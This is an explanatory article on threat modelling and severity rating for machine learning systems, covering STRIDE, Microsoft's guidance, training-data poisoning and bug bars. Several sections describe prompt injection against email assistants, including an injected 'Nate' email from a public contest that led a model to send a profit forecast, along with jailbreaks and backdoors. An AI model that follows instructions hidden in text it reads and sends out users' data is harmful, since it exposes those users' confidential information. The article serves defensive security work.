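# Threat modelling for machine learning systems and severity rating of ML security flaws

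## Threat models, bug bars and the machine learning pipeline

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, from a description of a system, who could attack it, where, and to what effect. The result, a threat model, is a structured record of these findings, the system's assets and the planned defences. A bug bar is a published table that assigns a severity to each kind of security flaw, which a company uses to decide what to fix and how soon. Both practices were developed for ordinary software. Since about 2018, Microsoft and others have adapted them to systems built on machine learning (ML), where part of a program's behaviour is learned from examples rather than written as code. Adapting them means deciding when a model's bad behaviour counts as a security vulnerability and how severe it is, a question that seldom arises so sharply with ordinary software.

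For ordinary software, "vulnerability" has a fairly settled meaning. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* adopts the wording of MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read data, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. For example, a shopping site has a vulnerability if it shows one customer another customer's address, but only an ordinary bug if it shows a shirt in the wrong colour.

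The CVE Program's glossary, as quoted by the vulnerability database VulDB, also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. This matters for ML because a spam filter can miss a spam message without any faulty code, and its makers expected some errors. Whether a missed message is a vulnerability then depends on what the makers had undertaken to prevent, such as an outsider choosing which messages get through.

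### Threat modelling

Threat modelling has four steps: draw the system, list the threats to it, decide on defences, and check that the defences hold. The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (Wong, Chekole and colleagues, 2021) gives each of these four elements a symbol. Lines called trust boundaries mark where data or control passes between parts of the diagram that are trusted to different degrees. A trust boundary separates the public internet from a company's private network, and one also separates two programs on the same machine. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross a boundary often need a check of who is calling and what the caller may do, and the receiving side may have to treat the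 data as untrusted.

In a small web shop, for example, the customer's browser is an outside party that sends orders over the internet to a web application. The application is a process, and it reads and writes a product database, which is a data store. Staff change prices through an administration page. One trust boundary runs between the browser and the application, because anyone can send the application any input.

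The team lists the threats to each element of the drawing by going through STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its six threat types.

| Threat type | What the attacker does | Property that suffers | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | Logs in with another customer's password |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Lowers a price in the database |
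| Repudiation | Does something, then denies it | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Denies placing an order, and the shop kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | Confidentiality | Reads other customers' addresses |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability | Floods the site with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | Authorisation | Opens the administration page as an ordinary customer |

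Suppose the administration page builds its database queries by pasting in text from the request. An attacker can then send text that the database executes as a command, a flaw called SQL injection. Microsoft wants the written threat to name the attacker, any preconditions, the action and the consequences. Here, the threat might read "an outsider who can reach the page sends a crafted request and reads or alters the product data". The developers defend against this by passing the incoming text to the database strictly as data. They also restrict the page's database account to limit the damage if that defence fails. A tester then sends hostile text to check whether the defence works.

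Microsoft recommends that engineers, testers and product owners spend at least two hours on a threat modelling session. The first hour is mostly for agreeing on how the system works. Microsoft also warns that STRIDE mainly helps beginners and can miss serious design flaws. The team has to question its assumptions, for example that every logged-in user means well or that the open-source code it depends on is clean. Microsoft's current list of assets to protect includes ML models and training data, alongside credit card numbers and medical images.

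### Why companies use a bug bar

Threat modelling, testing and outside researchers turn up more flaws than engineers can fix at once. Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 fixed almost 1,100 vulnerabilities, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That brought the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, the company had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI tools with much of the increase. In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), it describes an automated pipeline in which several models debate each candidate flaw and a second stage removes false alarms before the remaining flaws reach Windows engineers.

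Teams must decide which flaws to fix first, and people who judge case by case disagree. Under DREAD, Microsoft's earlier scheme, whoever filed a flaw scored it from 1 to 10 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then took the average. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives an invented example of an SQL injection flaw in an administration page. A developer scores it 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1, which averages 3.8. A tester who knows that attackers have automated tools for exploiting such flaws, and who notices that the affected users are administrators, gives it five tens. The two write the same sentence to justify their damage scores of 5 and 10. The team would have fixed the flaw before release if the tester had found it first, but might well have shipped the product with it if the developer had.

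The bug bar replaces the scores with a lookup table. The person filing the flaw records its STRIDE type, whether it affects a client or a server, and a few facts about scope, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how long the damage lasts. The table then gives one of four ranks: Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In Sullivan's implementation, the filer cannot edit that rank, and the team may treat the flaw as more severe than the table requires but never as less. An approaching release date does not affect the rank. Choosing the row still takes some judgement, since people can disagree about whether a scenario is "common" or "specific", but they now argue about a stated fact. Writing about bugs in general in *Does it meet the bar* (2004), Ben, a Microsoft program manager, said that when a triage meeting split over a bug, someone would ask whether it met the bar, and the answer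 ended the debate.

A flaw's severity rank affects how a company responds, but rarely determines the response alone. For Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates a security boundary or security feature that the company has undertaken to defend, and whether its severity meets the bar. If both are true, Microsoft normally releases a security update, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. Otherwise, it leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows by default. It does this with bypasses of User Account Control, the prompt that asks before a program makes system-wide changes, because it does not consider the prompt a robust defence. The same criteria list where Microsoft pays bounties to researchers for reporting flaws, including flaws in some features that get no security update by default.

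Deadlines can come from outside the company. In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies until October 16 to deal with a Windows flaw that attackers were already using, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026). Microsoft had ranked that flaw only Important. The rank and the urgency can differ because Microsoft rates a vulnerability by the worst theoretical outcome of exploitation, without estimating how likely exploitation is, as its *Security Update Severity Rating System* explains. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that by November 2026 vulnerabilities across all vendors had received some 95,000 CVE identifiers that year, while the agency had added 217 entries to its list of exploited flaws.

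Of the 1,413 flaws in the October release, 1,329 (94%) were rated Important, so the four-rank scale gave customers little help in deciding where to start. Microsoft has begun testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the environments they affect.

### The machine learning pipeline

A spam filter illustrates the stages of an ML system. The mail service first collects messages from its own users and perhaps from a public dataset. Each message is then labelled as spam or legitimate, and users do much of this labelling by pressing a "report spam" button. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers evaluate the trained model on messages not used in training, counting the spam it misses and the legitimate mail it blocks. They then deploy the model on the mail servers and choose a threshold, say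 a spam score of 0.9, above which a message goes to the junk folder. Inference means running the model on each incoming message to get a score. Spammers change their wording, so the service periodically retrains the model on newer messages.

A stranger's input to the web shop crosses the trust boundary as data and leaves the program unchanged, but a stranger's message to the spam filter can enter the next training set and change the filter's later decisions. A crude filter might judge the word "invoice" by the share of its appearances that are in spam. If the word appears in 40 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, that share is 20%. A competitor of a billing company then sends 150 junk messages containing the word, and users correctly report them all. The share rises to 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the filter starts blocking real invoices. The attack required no break-in and no false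 labels. Microsoft pointed out in its 2018 paper on securing AI that attackers do not need to compromise a dataset if they can freely contribute to it.

For this reason Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever supplied them. The threat model then includes the data stores and the machines that host them. Many of the review questions concern a particular stage. At collection, reviewers ask who can contribute to the data and whether the team would notice poisoning. At inference, they ask whether the model returns raw confidence scores that an outsider could record and use to copy it. At retraining, they ask whether the team can isolate the bad examples and go back to an earlier model. The last question has no close counterpart in the web shop, where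 the developers can repair the administration page by rewriting a few lines. To repair a poisoned filter, the service has to find the offending messages among perhaps millions and retrain the filter.

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An assistant built on one has the same stages, but different companies often carry them out. A supplier collects the data and trains the model. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, adds written instructions and connects the model to tools, ordinary programs that can search a mailbox or send a message. Say a user asks the assistant to read this week's invoices and write to the bookkeeper about anything overdue. The application puts the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoices into a single input. The model answers with text, part of which the application interprets as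 a command to a tool. The application then adds the tool's result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished.

Two features of this loop matter for security. The model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can work as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. The model's output also triggers actions, often with the user's own permissions. An error by the spam filter puts a message in the wrong folder, but an assistant that follows the hidden sentence may send the user's files to a stranger, which is a conventional loss of confidentiality. A severity scheme has to treat this differently from the same model insulting the user who is typing to it, which leaks nothing and gives nobody additional rights.

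### How the subject began

Microsoft's 2018 paper addressed security engineering leaders across the industry. Besides warning about open datasets, Microsoft reported that models were largely unable to tell malicious input from harmless but unusual data. It asked for forensic records that would let engineers trace a decision back to the data that influenced it. In November 2019, a working group of AETHER, Microsoft's internal body on AI ethics, followed with practical guidance. Marshall and colleagues wrote their threat-modelling guide so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss attacks without learning each other's trade. The same four authors also wrote a supplement to the bug bar for triaging ML flaws, and organised both documents around a catalogue of attacks called *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*.

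In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees, to find out how much industry needed such help. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, more worried about fraudulent email and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits already resisted such attacks because large companies had released them.

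The study gives two versions of its best-known figure. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. In the findings and the accompanying table, the figure is 22 out of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The lower count, 88% of those who answered, is the one to use. Other totals are slightly off as well. Each of the 28 organisations could name only one attack as the most damaging to its business, yet the answers add up to 29: ten for poisoning, six for model stealing, and the rest spread over four other attacks. The breakdown by sector also adds up to 29.

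These slips barely affect the findings, but the sample limits how far they generalise. Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they included no startups, that most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe, and that security-sensitive fields dominated. All the interviewers worked for Microsoft, and two of them had just co-written the guidance that respondents said they wanted. The study is now a historical record of what a few mostly large organisations thought around the start of 2020. Prompt injection was not among the attacks respondents could choose from, and nobody chose the ML supply chain as the greatest danger.

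The interviewers had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on ML, modelled on the one MITRE keeps for conventional intrusions. In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released one, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear" how to score ML vulnerabilities for risk and impact, although two of them had co-written a bug bar for such flaws only months before.

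## Drawing the system: assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The diagram of an ML system has to start further back than the web shop's, which can start at the customer's browser. It starts with the people who supplied the training data, because they can change what the trained model does. For the spam filter, the outside parties include everyone who sends mail, the users who press "report spam" and the publisher of any public dataset. They also include any contractors the mail service pays to label messages and, if it starts from a model that another company trained, that company. The training program and the running model are processes, while the collected messages and the saved model file are data stores. Trust boundaries separate the outside parties from the service. Another boundary runs in front of the query interface, through which other programs send the model an input and receive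 its output.

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (2020) covers a hobby project, a small web service that judges whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. Besides the usual passwords and keys, its assets include the training images, the saved model, the notebook holding the training code and the public query interface. From the diagram alone, Microsoft's threat modelling software proposed 96 threats, many of them repetitive. One serious threat, that an attacker might corrupt the model by uploading thousands of mislabelled pictures, did not apply because the service never trained on uploads. The diagram therefore had no arrow from the upload page to the training images. If a later version trained on users' uploads, the diagram would need that arrow and the threat would apply.

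### Microsoft's review questions of 2019

Marshall and colleagues wrote several dozen questions to help reviewers find such elements and arrows. The questions cover the training data and its suppliers, the harm a model's actions could do to customers, and the outside parties a system depends on or serves.

Many of the questions concern whether a team would notice poisoning, because a poisoned model keeps running and returns some wrong answers without reporting an error. Reviewers ask how the team would learn of wrong outputs, what measurements would reveal a shift in the training data, and whether the team could trace a sudden fall in the model's confidence to the data that caused it. To answer any of these, the team needs a record of normal values, such as the usual daily share of reported spam. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in ML, because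 there was no standard way to detect it and many teams depended on unchecked public data.

Asking who can contribute data turns up outside parties missing from the drawing. Does the system train on what users type? Do customers supply training data directly, and what could a hostile customer do? If the data come from an online source, can its owner detect a break-in and warn the people who use the data? Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains on oil futures data copied from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can alter the company's model without breaking into the company's own machines. The website therefore needs its own trust boundary, even if it has a good reputation.

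Most drawings show no arrow from the training data to the customer. Reviewers consider one when they work through the questions about outputs, because a model's answers can carry traces of the examples it learned from. For each way of querying the model, they ask whether an outsider could use it to recover training data or work out how the model functions. They also ask whether the model returns more than the task requires. A mail program needs only the folder a message belongs in. If the model also returns a score, such as 0.9137, a spammer can use it to check whether the latest change of wording helped. Reviewers also ask how quickly the company could cut off a business partner that builds its own products on the interface, since the partner's users reach the model too and the company may not know who they are.

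The questions about recovery help the team check whether it has kept the records it would need. Suppose the mail service retrains its filter every week and discovers in June that junk sent in March has skewed it. The service needs a record of when each message entered the training set, and it needs the last model from before the attack, because last week's model would be skewed too.

### Shostack's objections

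In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack welcomed Microsoft's documents but thought they needed diagrams. He took his example from the catalogue of attacks behind the guide, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). *Failure Modes* describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, and states that this takes "no special privileges". Shostack sketched the system and found that the attacker needs permission to write to the clinic's image store, because an altered copy of the image has no effect until it is back in that store.

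Siva Kumar and colleagues were considering a narrower case, in which the attacker prepares the noise offline and submits the image as an ordinary query. Their statement is accurate wherever the attacker is allowed to supply the input. A clinic that uploads its own scans to an insurer's model could add the noise first, using only its normal account. In a hospital where images go straight from the scanner to the store, the same attack would require a break-in or an accomplice on the staff. The attack is mathematically identical in both settings, but its severity may well differ because a bug bar can take account of the access an attacker needs, which only the diagram shows.

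Shostack also doubted that trust boundaries had changed. Microsoft had put its questions under the heading "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries", but he read the section as advice to consider where training data come from, which means keeping track of all the boundaries rather than viewing them differently. He was right about the classifiers of 2019, because the oil futures website is behind the same kind of boundary as any other supplier.

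Language models make trust boundaries harder to draw. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that AI systems "collapse" the clear boundaries of conventional software, a stronger claim than it made in 2019. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem more exactly. A database keeps a command separate from the data it works on, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it enforces no boundary between instructions and data in its input. An analyst can still draw a boundary there, but no component will enforce it, so the checks have to go before or after the model. "Collapse" is accurate for the model's input but too strong for the rest of the system, where ordinary code can still block an email from being sent or a file from being opened.

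Shostack's third objection was to timing, because questions written for a review suggest that a security adviser arrives when the product is nearly finished. He rephrased several of them for the start of a project, such as "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", and added one about how the team will bring in each new data source. A team that learns in its first week that it may need to remove bad examples can record where each example came from, which may be impossible to reconstruct just before release.

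Microsoft's later guidance is largely consistent with his view. *Complete AI threat modeling* includes documenting data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions in the design phase. The February 2026 post describes security staff and engineers modelling threats together, and warns against treating security policy as a checklist.

### Guidance for generative and agentic systems

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also from 2026, covers systems that generate text or images, as well as agents, in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It recommends that teams begin by identifying what they want to protect, including sensitive data, users' safety, users' trust in the system, and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions.

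Shostack recommends a different starting point. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he criticised a threat model that an AI had written for some sample code. The threat model opened with assets and likely attackers, and its list of assets mixed targets, methods of attack and consequences. He wrote that modern practice starts with a framework of four questions, the first of which is what the team is working on. He was not discussing Microsoft's guidance, but the criticism partly applies to it. "User trust" is worth protecting, but it is not part of any data store or data flow, so a team cannot defend it until someone identifies which element of the system could damage it. Microsoft partly addresses this in its next step by telling teams to study the system as it actually operates rather than the simplified version in the design documents.

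For an application built on a language model, the drawing includes how the application assembles the prompt, the complete text it sends to the model. Microsoft wants teams to treat this assembly as a security boundary in its own right. Ordinary code can identify which passages came from the operator, the user or a stranger's email until they are combined, after which a stranger's words can pass for the operator's. Assembly is therefore the last point at which the application can reliably label passages by origin, leave some out, or rule out certain actions because the prompt contains strangers' text.

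Text also reaches the prompt by easily overlooked routes. A tool comes with a description that tells the model what the tool does, and a dishonest supplier can hide instructions there. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which reports a year of test attacks by the company's staff, advises teams to treat these descriptions as code and watch for changes in them. It gives similar advice about the material an agent accumulates during a long session, since a harmless-looking passage that enters early can bias decisions many steps later.

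Microsoft also tells teams to decide which actions the system must never take, whatever the benefit. For example, an email assistant might be barred from writing to any address the user hasn't named or approved. Ordinary code that checks each recipient against a list of those addresses will enforce this limit whatever the model writes, whereas an attacker's text might lead the model to ignore an instruction in its prompt.

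The guidance assumes that some attacks will succeed and concentrates on limiting the damage. Traditional threat modelling also allows for failed defences, although Microsoft describes it as assuming that risks can be "100% mitigated". The web shop's developers, for example, restricted the database account because their first defence might fail. But that first defence removes the cause of SQL injection, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent. Protection then depends much more on narrow permissions, approved lists of destinations and human confirmation of irreversible actions. The drawbacks Microsoft lists are extra development work, slower responses and the labour of reviewing logs and approvals. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

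### Ranking by impact, responding by likelihood

Risk managers have traditionally multiplied a failure's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft argues that this method fails for very large systems because a low likelihood makes a severe failure look negligible. It proposes setting a threat's priority by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Human reviewers can handle a rare but severe failure, while a frequent one needs automatic controls.

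A failure that occurs once in a million interactions happens about once every 100 days in a service with 10,000 interactions a day, and about 1,000 times a day in a service with a billion.

Expected daily harm is still the number of interactions per day, times the chance of failure in each, times the harm done by one failure. Leaving out the number of interactions gives false comfort, but including it doesn't change how two flaws in the same product rank against each other. Suppose one flaw leaks a private document once in a million interactions and does 1,000 units of harm each time, while another garbles a summary once in a thousand interactions and does 1 unit. Each causes an average of 0.001 units of harm per interaction, or a million units a day at a billion interactions a day, so the two rank equally at any scale.

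Putting the leak first therefore needs a reason other than scale. One reason is that many small harms do not always add up to a serious one. A company can correct a garbled summary but cannot make a published medical record private again. A better reason is that attackers search for an input that works and then reuse it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to their chances of success.

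*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. They submitted 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 triggered the mail tool, and some 3,000 of those also got past the defences, a success rate of 1.4%, or roughly one in 70. This illustrates how little protection a low success rate gives against an attacker who can keep trying. The figure does not predict the risk to any particular product, because failed attempts carried no penalty and the contest mixed easy and hard set-ups.

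Still, a ranking that ignores likelihood loses information. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on other models of the time, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 58% against GPT-4o. The worst outcome is the same for each model in the same assistant, so a ranking by impact would rate all three equally. A company running all three would want to know that the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against GPT-4o as against SecAlign. Ranking by impact alone can also lead engineers to fix a disastrous flaw that requires a break-in at the data centre before a less serious one that criminals exploit every day.

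Even in the role Microsoft leaves for it, likelihood should be measured in incidents per day, because the choice between human review and automatic controls depends on that number. A failure rate of one in a million can still produce too many cases for people to review. At 1,000 cases a day and 15 minutes a case, the review would take 250 hours daily, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. A workable compromise is to rank flaws by impact and order those within the same rank by how many incidents the team expects, allowing for attackers who keep trying.

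### An email assistant, boundary by boundary

Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the built-in AI assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers divided the system into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and then looked for the assistant's tools that moved data between them, such as the one that searched the browsing history. In *Appsec roundup* (2026), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack would have liked external web servers to be shown as outside parties. The equivalent for an email assistant is to draw both the strangers who write to the user and those who receive what the assistant sends.

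The assistant here resembles the one in the contest. A user asks a question about work, and a retriever finds the ten most relevant messages in the mailbox. The application combines these messages with the question, the operator's instructions, the conversation history and a description of the send-mail tool, then sends the resulting prompt to a model on a supplier's servers. The application carries out any send-mail command in the model's answer with the user's authority. The outside parties are the user, the senders, the recipients, the model supplier and the company that made the tool. The data stores are the mailbox, the operator's instructions and the conversation history. The processes are the application, the retriever, the model and the tool.

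| Boundary | What crosses it | Who can influence it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet to mailbox | Incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address | Spam filtering; a mark on outside mail |
| User to application | The question | The user, or a thief with the user's password | Login |
| Mailbox to prompt | Ten retrieved messages | Everyone who has written to the user | A label of origin on each message; limits on the actions that may follow |
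| Tool maker to prompt | The tool's description | The tool maker | A fixed version; review of every change |
| History to prompt | Earlier questions, mail and answers | Anyone whose mail the assistant has already read | A record of origin; a limit on how much it carries over |
| Application to model supplier, and back | The whole prompt; the model's answer | The supplier, or an intruder there | Encryption; no more mail than the question needs |
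| Model's answer to send-mail tool | Recipient and text | Everyone whose words are in the prompt | A check of the recipient in ordinary code; the user's approval |
| Send-mail tool to internet | Outgoing mail | Everyone whose words are in the prompt | A scan for confidential data; a log |

The boundary between the mailbox and the prompt is the easiest to miss. Strangers wrote much of the mail, but it would look trustworthy on an ordinary diagram because the mailbox belongs to the user and sits inside the operator's systems.

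In one stage of the contest, an attack had to pass through every part of the system in the drawing. The user asked about the second-quarter budget, and another message in the mailbox contained the profit forecast. The attacker's email first had to rank among the ten most relevant, so some contestants filled its subject line with suitable words. It then had to make the model call the tool with the forecast in the text and an address fixed by the organisers as the recipient. Filtering incoming mail offers only partial protection, because a good attack can read like normal correspondence. One successful entry was a chatty note from "Nate", who asked for a confirmation to be sent urgently and promised pizza and beer in return.

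The last boundary is between the model's answer and the tool. According to a rule David C passes on from an online discussion, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger may not send mail in the user's name, so an assistant that has read a stranger's message may not either. Strictly applied, the rule would stop the assistant from reading invoices and then writing to the bookkeeper, which is the sort of job people want it to do.

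A milder version lets the assistant draft the message and the user approve it. Microsoft reports that human approval was the control its testers defeated most consistently, partly because people who receive many requests stop reading them. It recommends generating the approval request from the actual tool command, so that the user sees the real recipient and text instead of the model's description of them. The application could also use ordinary code, which doesn't depend on the user's attention, to refuse any recipient who is neither in the user's address book nor named in the question. David C advises assuming that, without such a check, an attacker can do everything that direct access to the tool would allow, which here means sending any retrieved message to anyone in the user's name. The check would still let an attacker send misleading or confidential mail to the permitted recipients.

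## Listing the threats: STRIDE and attack catalogues

The diagram shows where data crosses a boundary, but the team still has to work out what could go wrong there. The team can go through STRIDE's six threat types for each element of the diagram. It can also start from a published catalogue of attacks on ML and check which ones the system allows.

### STRIDE applied to a spam filter

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 for ordinary software, so an analyst has to broaden its categories to cover a machine learning model. The table does this for the spam filter, assuming that other companies can also send it messages for scoring.

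| Threat type | Training set | Model file | Query interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider poses as a labelling contractor | A harmful file passes for the supplier's model | A fake service poses as the filter and collects the mail sent to it |
| Tampering | An intruder changes labels, or a spammer sends mail chosen to skew the next training run | An intruder alters the weights | A spammer words a message so that the filter misjudges it |
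| Repudiation | Nobody recorded who added a batch of examples | Nobody recorded which data produced this version | Without a log, a customer who copied the model can deny it |
| Information disclosure | An intruder copies private messages | An intruder copies the weights | The scores reveal whether a message was in the training set, or help an outsider rebuild the model |
| Denial of service | An intruder deletes the examples | An intruder corrupts the file | Someone sends inputs that take unusually long to process |
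| Elevation of privilege | A user who may only report spam gains the right to edit every label | The file contains code that runs when a program loads it | Customers reach functions reserved for staff |

Most of these entries describe familiar break-ins. In the unfamiliar ones, the attacker does only what any user is allowed to do, such as sending mail or requesting a score. *TRACE* (2026), a survey of threat modelling methods, notes that STRIDE's categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. This omission matters little for the web shop, where a stranger who changes a price has almost certainly broken a rule. It matters more for the spam filter, because the spammer was allowed to send the mail that skews it. *TRACE* also lists more general weaknesses: STRIDE produces too many threats for a large diagram, its results depend on how well the diagram is drawn,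 and it does not rank the threats.

### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published an early adaptation, STRIDE-AI, in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Their method starts with the assets that each stage of the pipeline produces or uses. The team works out how each asset could fail, using failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from reliability engineering. It then identifies the security property that the failure would damage and matches that property to a STRIDE threat type. For example, wrong labels in a training set would damage the labels' integrity, which corresponds to tampering. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, notes that STRIDE-AI has no severity score, so a team ends up with an unranked list.

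Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, used the same name for a separate framework without citing the earlier work. They give each STRIDE type one meaning for AI:

- Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model.
- Tampering becomes poisoning of data or models.
- Repudiation becomes the inability to trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a model's answers.
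- Denial of service becomes exhaustion of computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which includes jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules.

The team maps the data flows and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", then uses the six meanings to list threats at each boundary. Next it draws attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it, and finally it chooses defences according to a risk score. The score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is Critical, 12 to 19 is High, 6 to 11 is Medium, and 5 or less is Low.

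The mapping has a large gap, because none of the six meanings covers adversarial perturbation, although the framework recommends a tool that tests for it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights. Such an attack can score at most 5, so the scale oddly ranks it Low even if it plants a backdoor in a model that reads cancer scans.

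The researchers tried the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and put clear markers around the emails. The rates for individual attack types look rounded, since 30 runs of each type cannot give exactly 85%.

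Before these changes, the risk score was 4 × 5 = 20, just enough for Critical. An assessor who put the likelihood at 3 instead of 4 would have got 15 and rated the flaw High. The caption to the risk matrix sets the threshold for Critical at more than 20, which would also make a score of 20 High. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on judgement and plan a study with several assessors.

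The impact score of 5 is doubtful too. In their example, an email contains instructions for the chatbot to make a customer an administrator and list the user database, and the chatbot answers with names and passwords. Their description of the set-up includes neither a database nor a tool that could change anyone's rights. The model may have made up the passwords, in which case nothing leaked. An analyst has to check whether the passwords were real before calling the result a security flaw.

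### A STRIDE matrix for a pedestrian detector

In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. Their diagram has 16 elements: two outside parties, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. They rated the likelihood of each of the six threat types for every element and used colours to show impact. Of the 96 likelihood ratings, six are High. Four of these are for spoofing and tampering, at the source of the images and on the flow that brings them in. The other two are for denial of service, on that same flow and at the deployed detector, which is the last process.

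The matrix shows how hard it is to classify ML attacks consistently. Zhang and colleagues put poisoned images and adversarial inputs under spoofing, and also describe manipulated images under tampering. They write that the deployed detector faces a high risk from adversarial inputs, but the matrix rates spoofing Low and tampering Medium for that detector, so someone who looked it up there would not find the high risk.

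Filing the same attack under more than one STRIDE type does little harm in a threat list, because the team has still noticed the attack. Inconsistent filing is a bigger problem in a bug bar, where the person filing a flaw starts by choosing its STRIDE type. If one engineer files a poisoned dataset under spoofing and another files it under tampering, they look in different rows of the table and may assign different severities.

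### Catalogues of known attacks

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the catalogue behind Microsoft's 2019 review questions, contains 11 attacks and six unintended failures. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also note whether the published examples required inside knowledge of the model, and whether the attacker breaks an access rule. Their answer to the last question is "no" for seven attacks:

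- adversarial perturbation
- the same attack carried out with physical objects, such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition
- poisoning
- model inversion
- membership inference
- model extraction
- reprogramming, in which an outsider makes a model do a different job, such as solving the picture puzzles that keep bots off websites

The answer is "yes" when an attacker tampers with a model download, plants a backdoor or exploits an ordinary software bug, and when a supplier recovers a customer's training data. The answers are less certain in the detailed commentary. Whether the supplier breaks a rule depends on the contract, and a "no" also depends on how the input reaches the model, as Shostack's X-ray example showed.

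The catalogue's definition of integrity is too narrow for its own entries. It requires that only authorised parties can modify the system, but a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter doesn't modify the filter. Siva Kumar and colleagues still classify perturbation as an integrity attack, which makes sense only if integrity also covers an outsider's control over the output. A company that applied the definition literally would have no grounds for treating the reworded message as a security flaw.

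The six unintended failures have no attacker. They include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room and an image model that fails in fog. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the loss as "safety of the system" rather than confidentiality, integrity or availability. A car that misses a pedestrian does the same damage whether the cause is fog or a printed pattern, but only the printed pattern involves an attacker whom a security team could stop. The 2019 catalogue does not include prompt injection. Microsoft later covered agents in a separate taxonomy, introduced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

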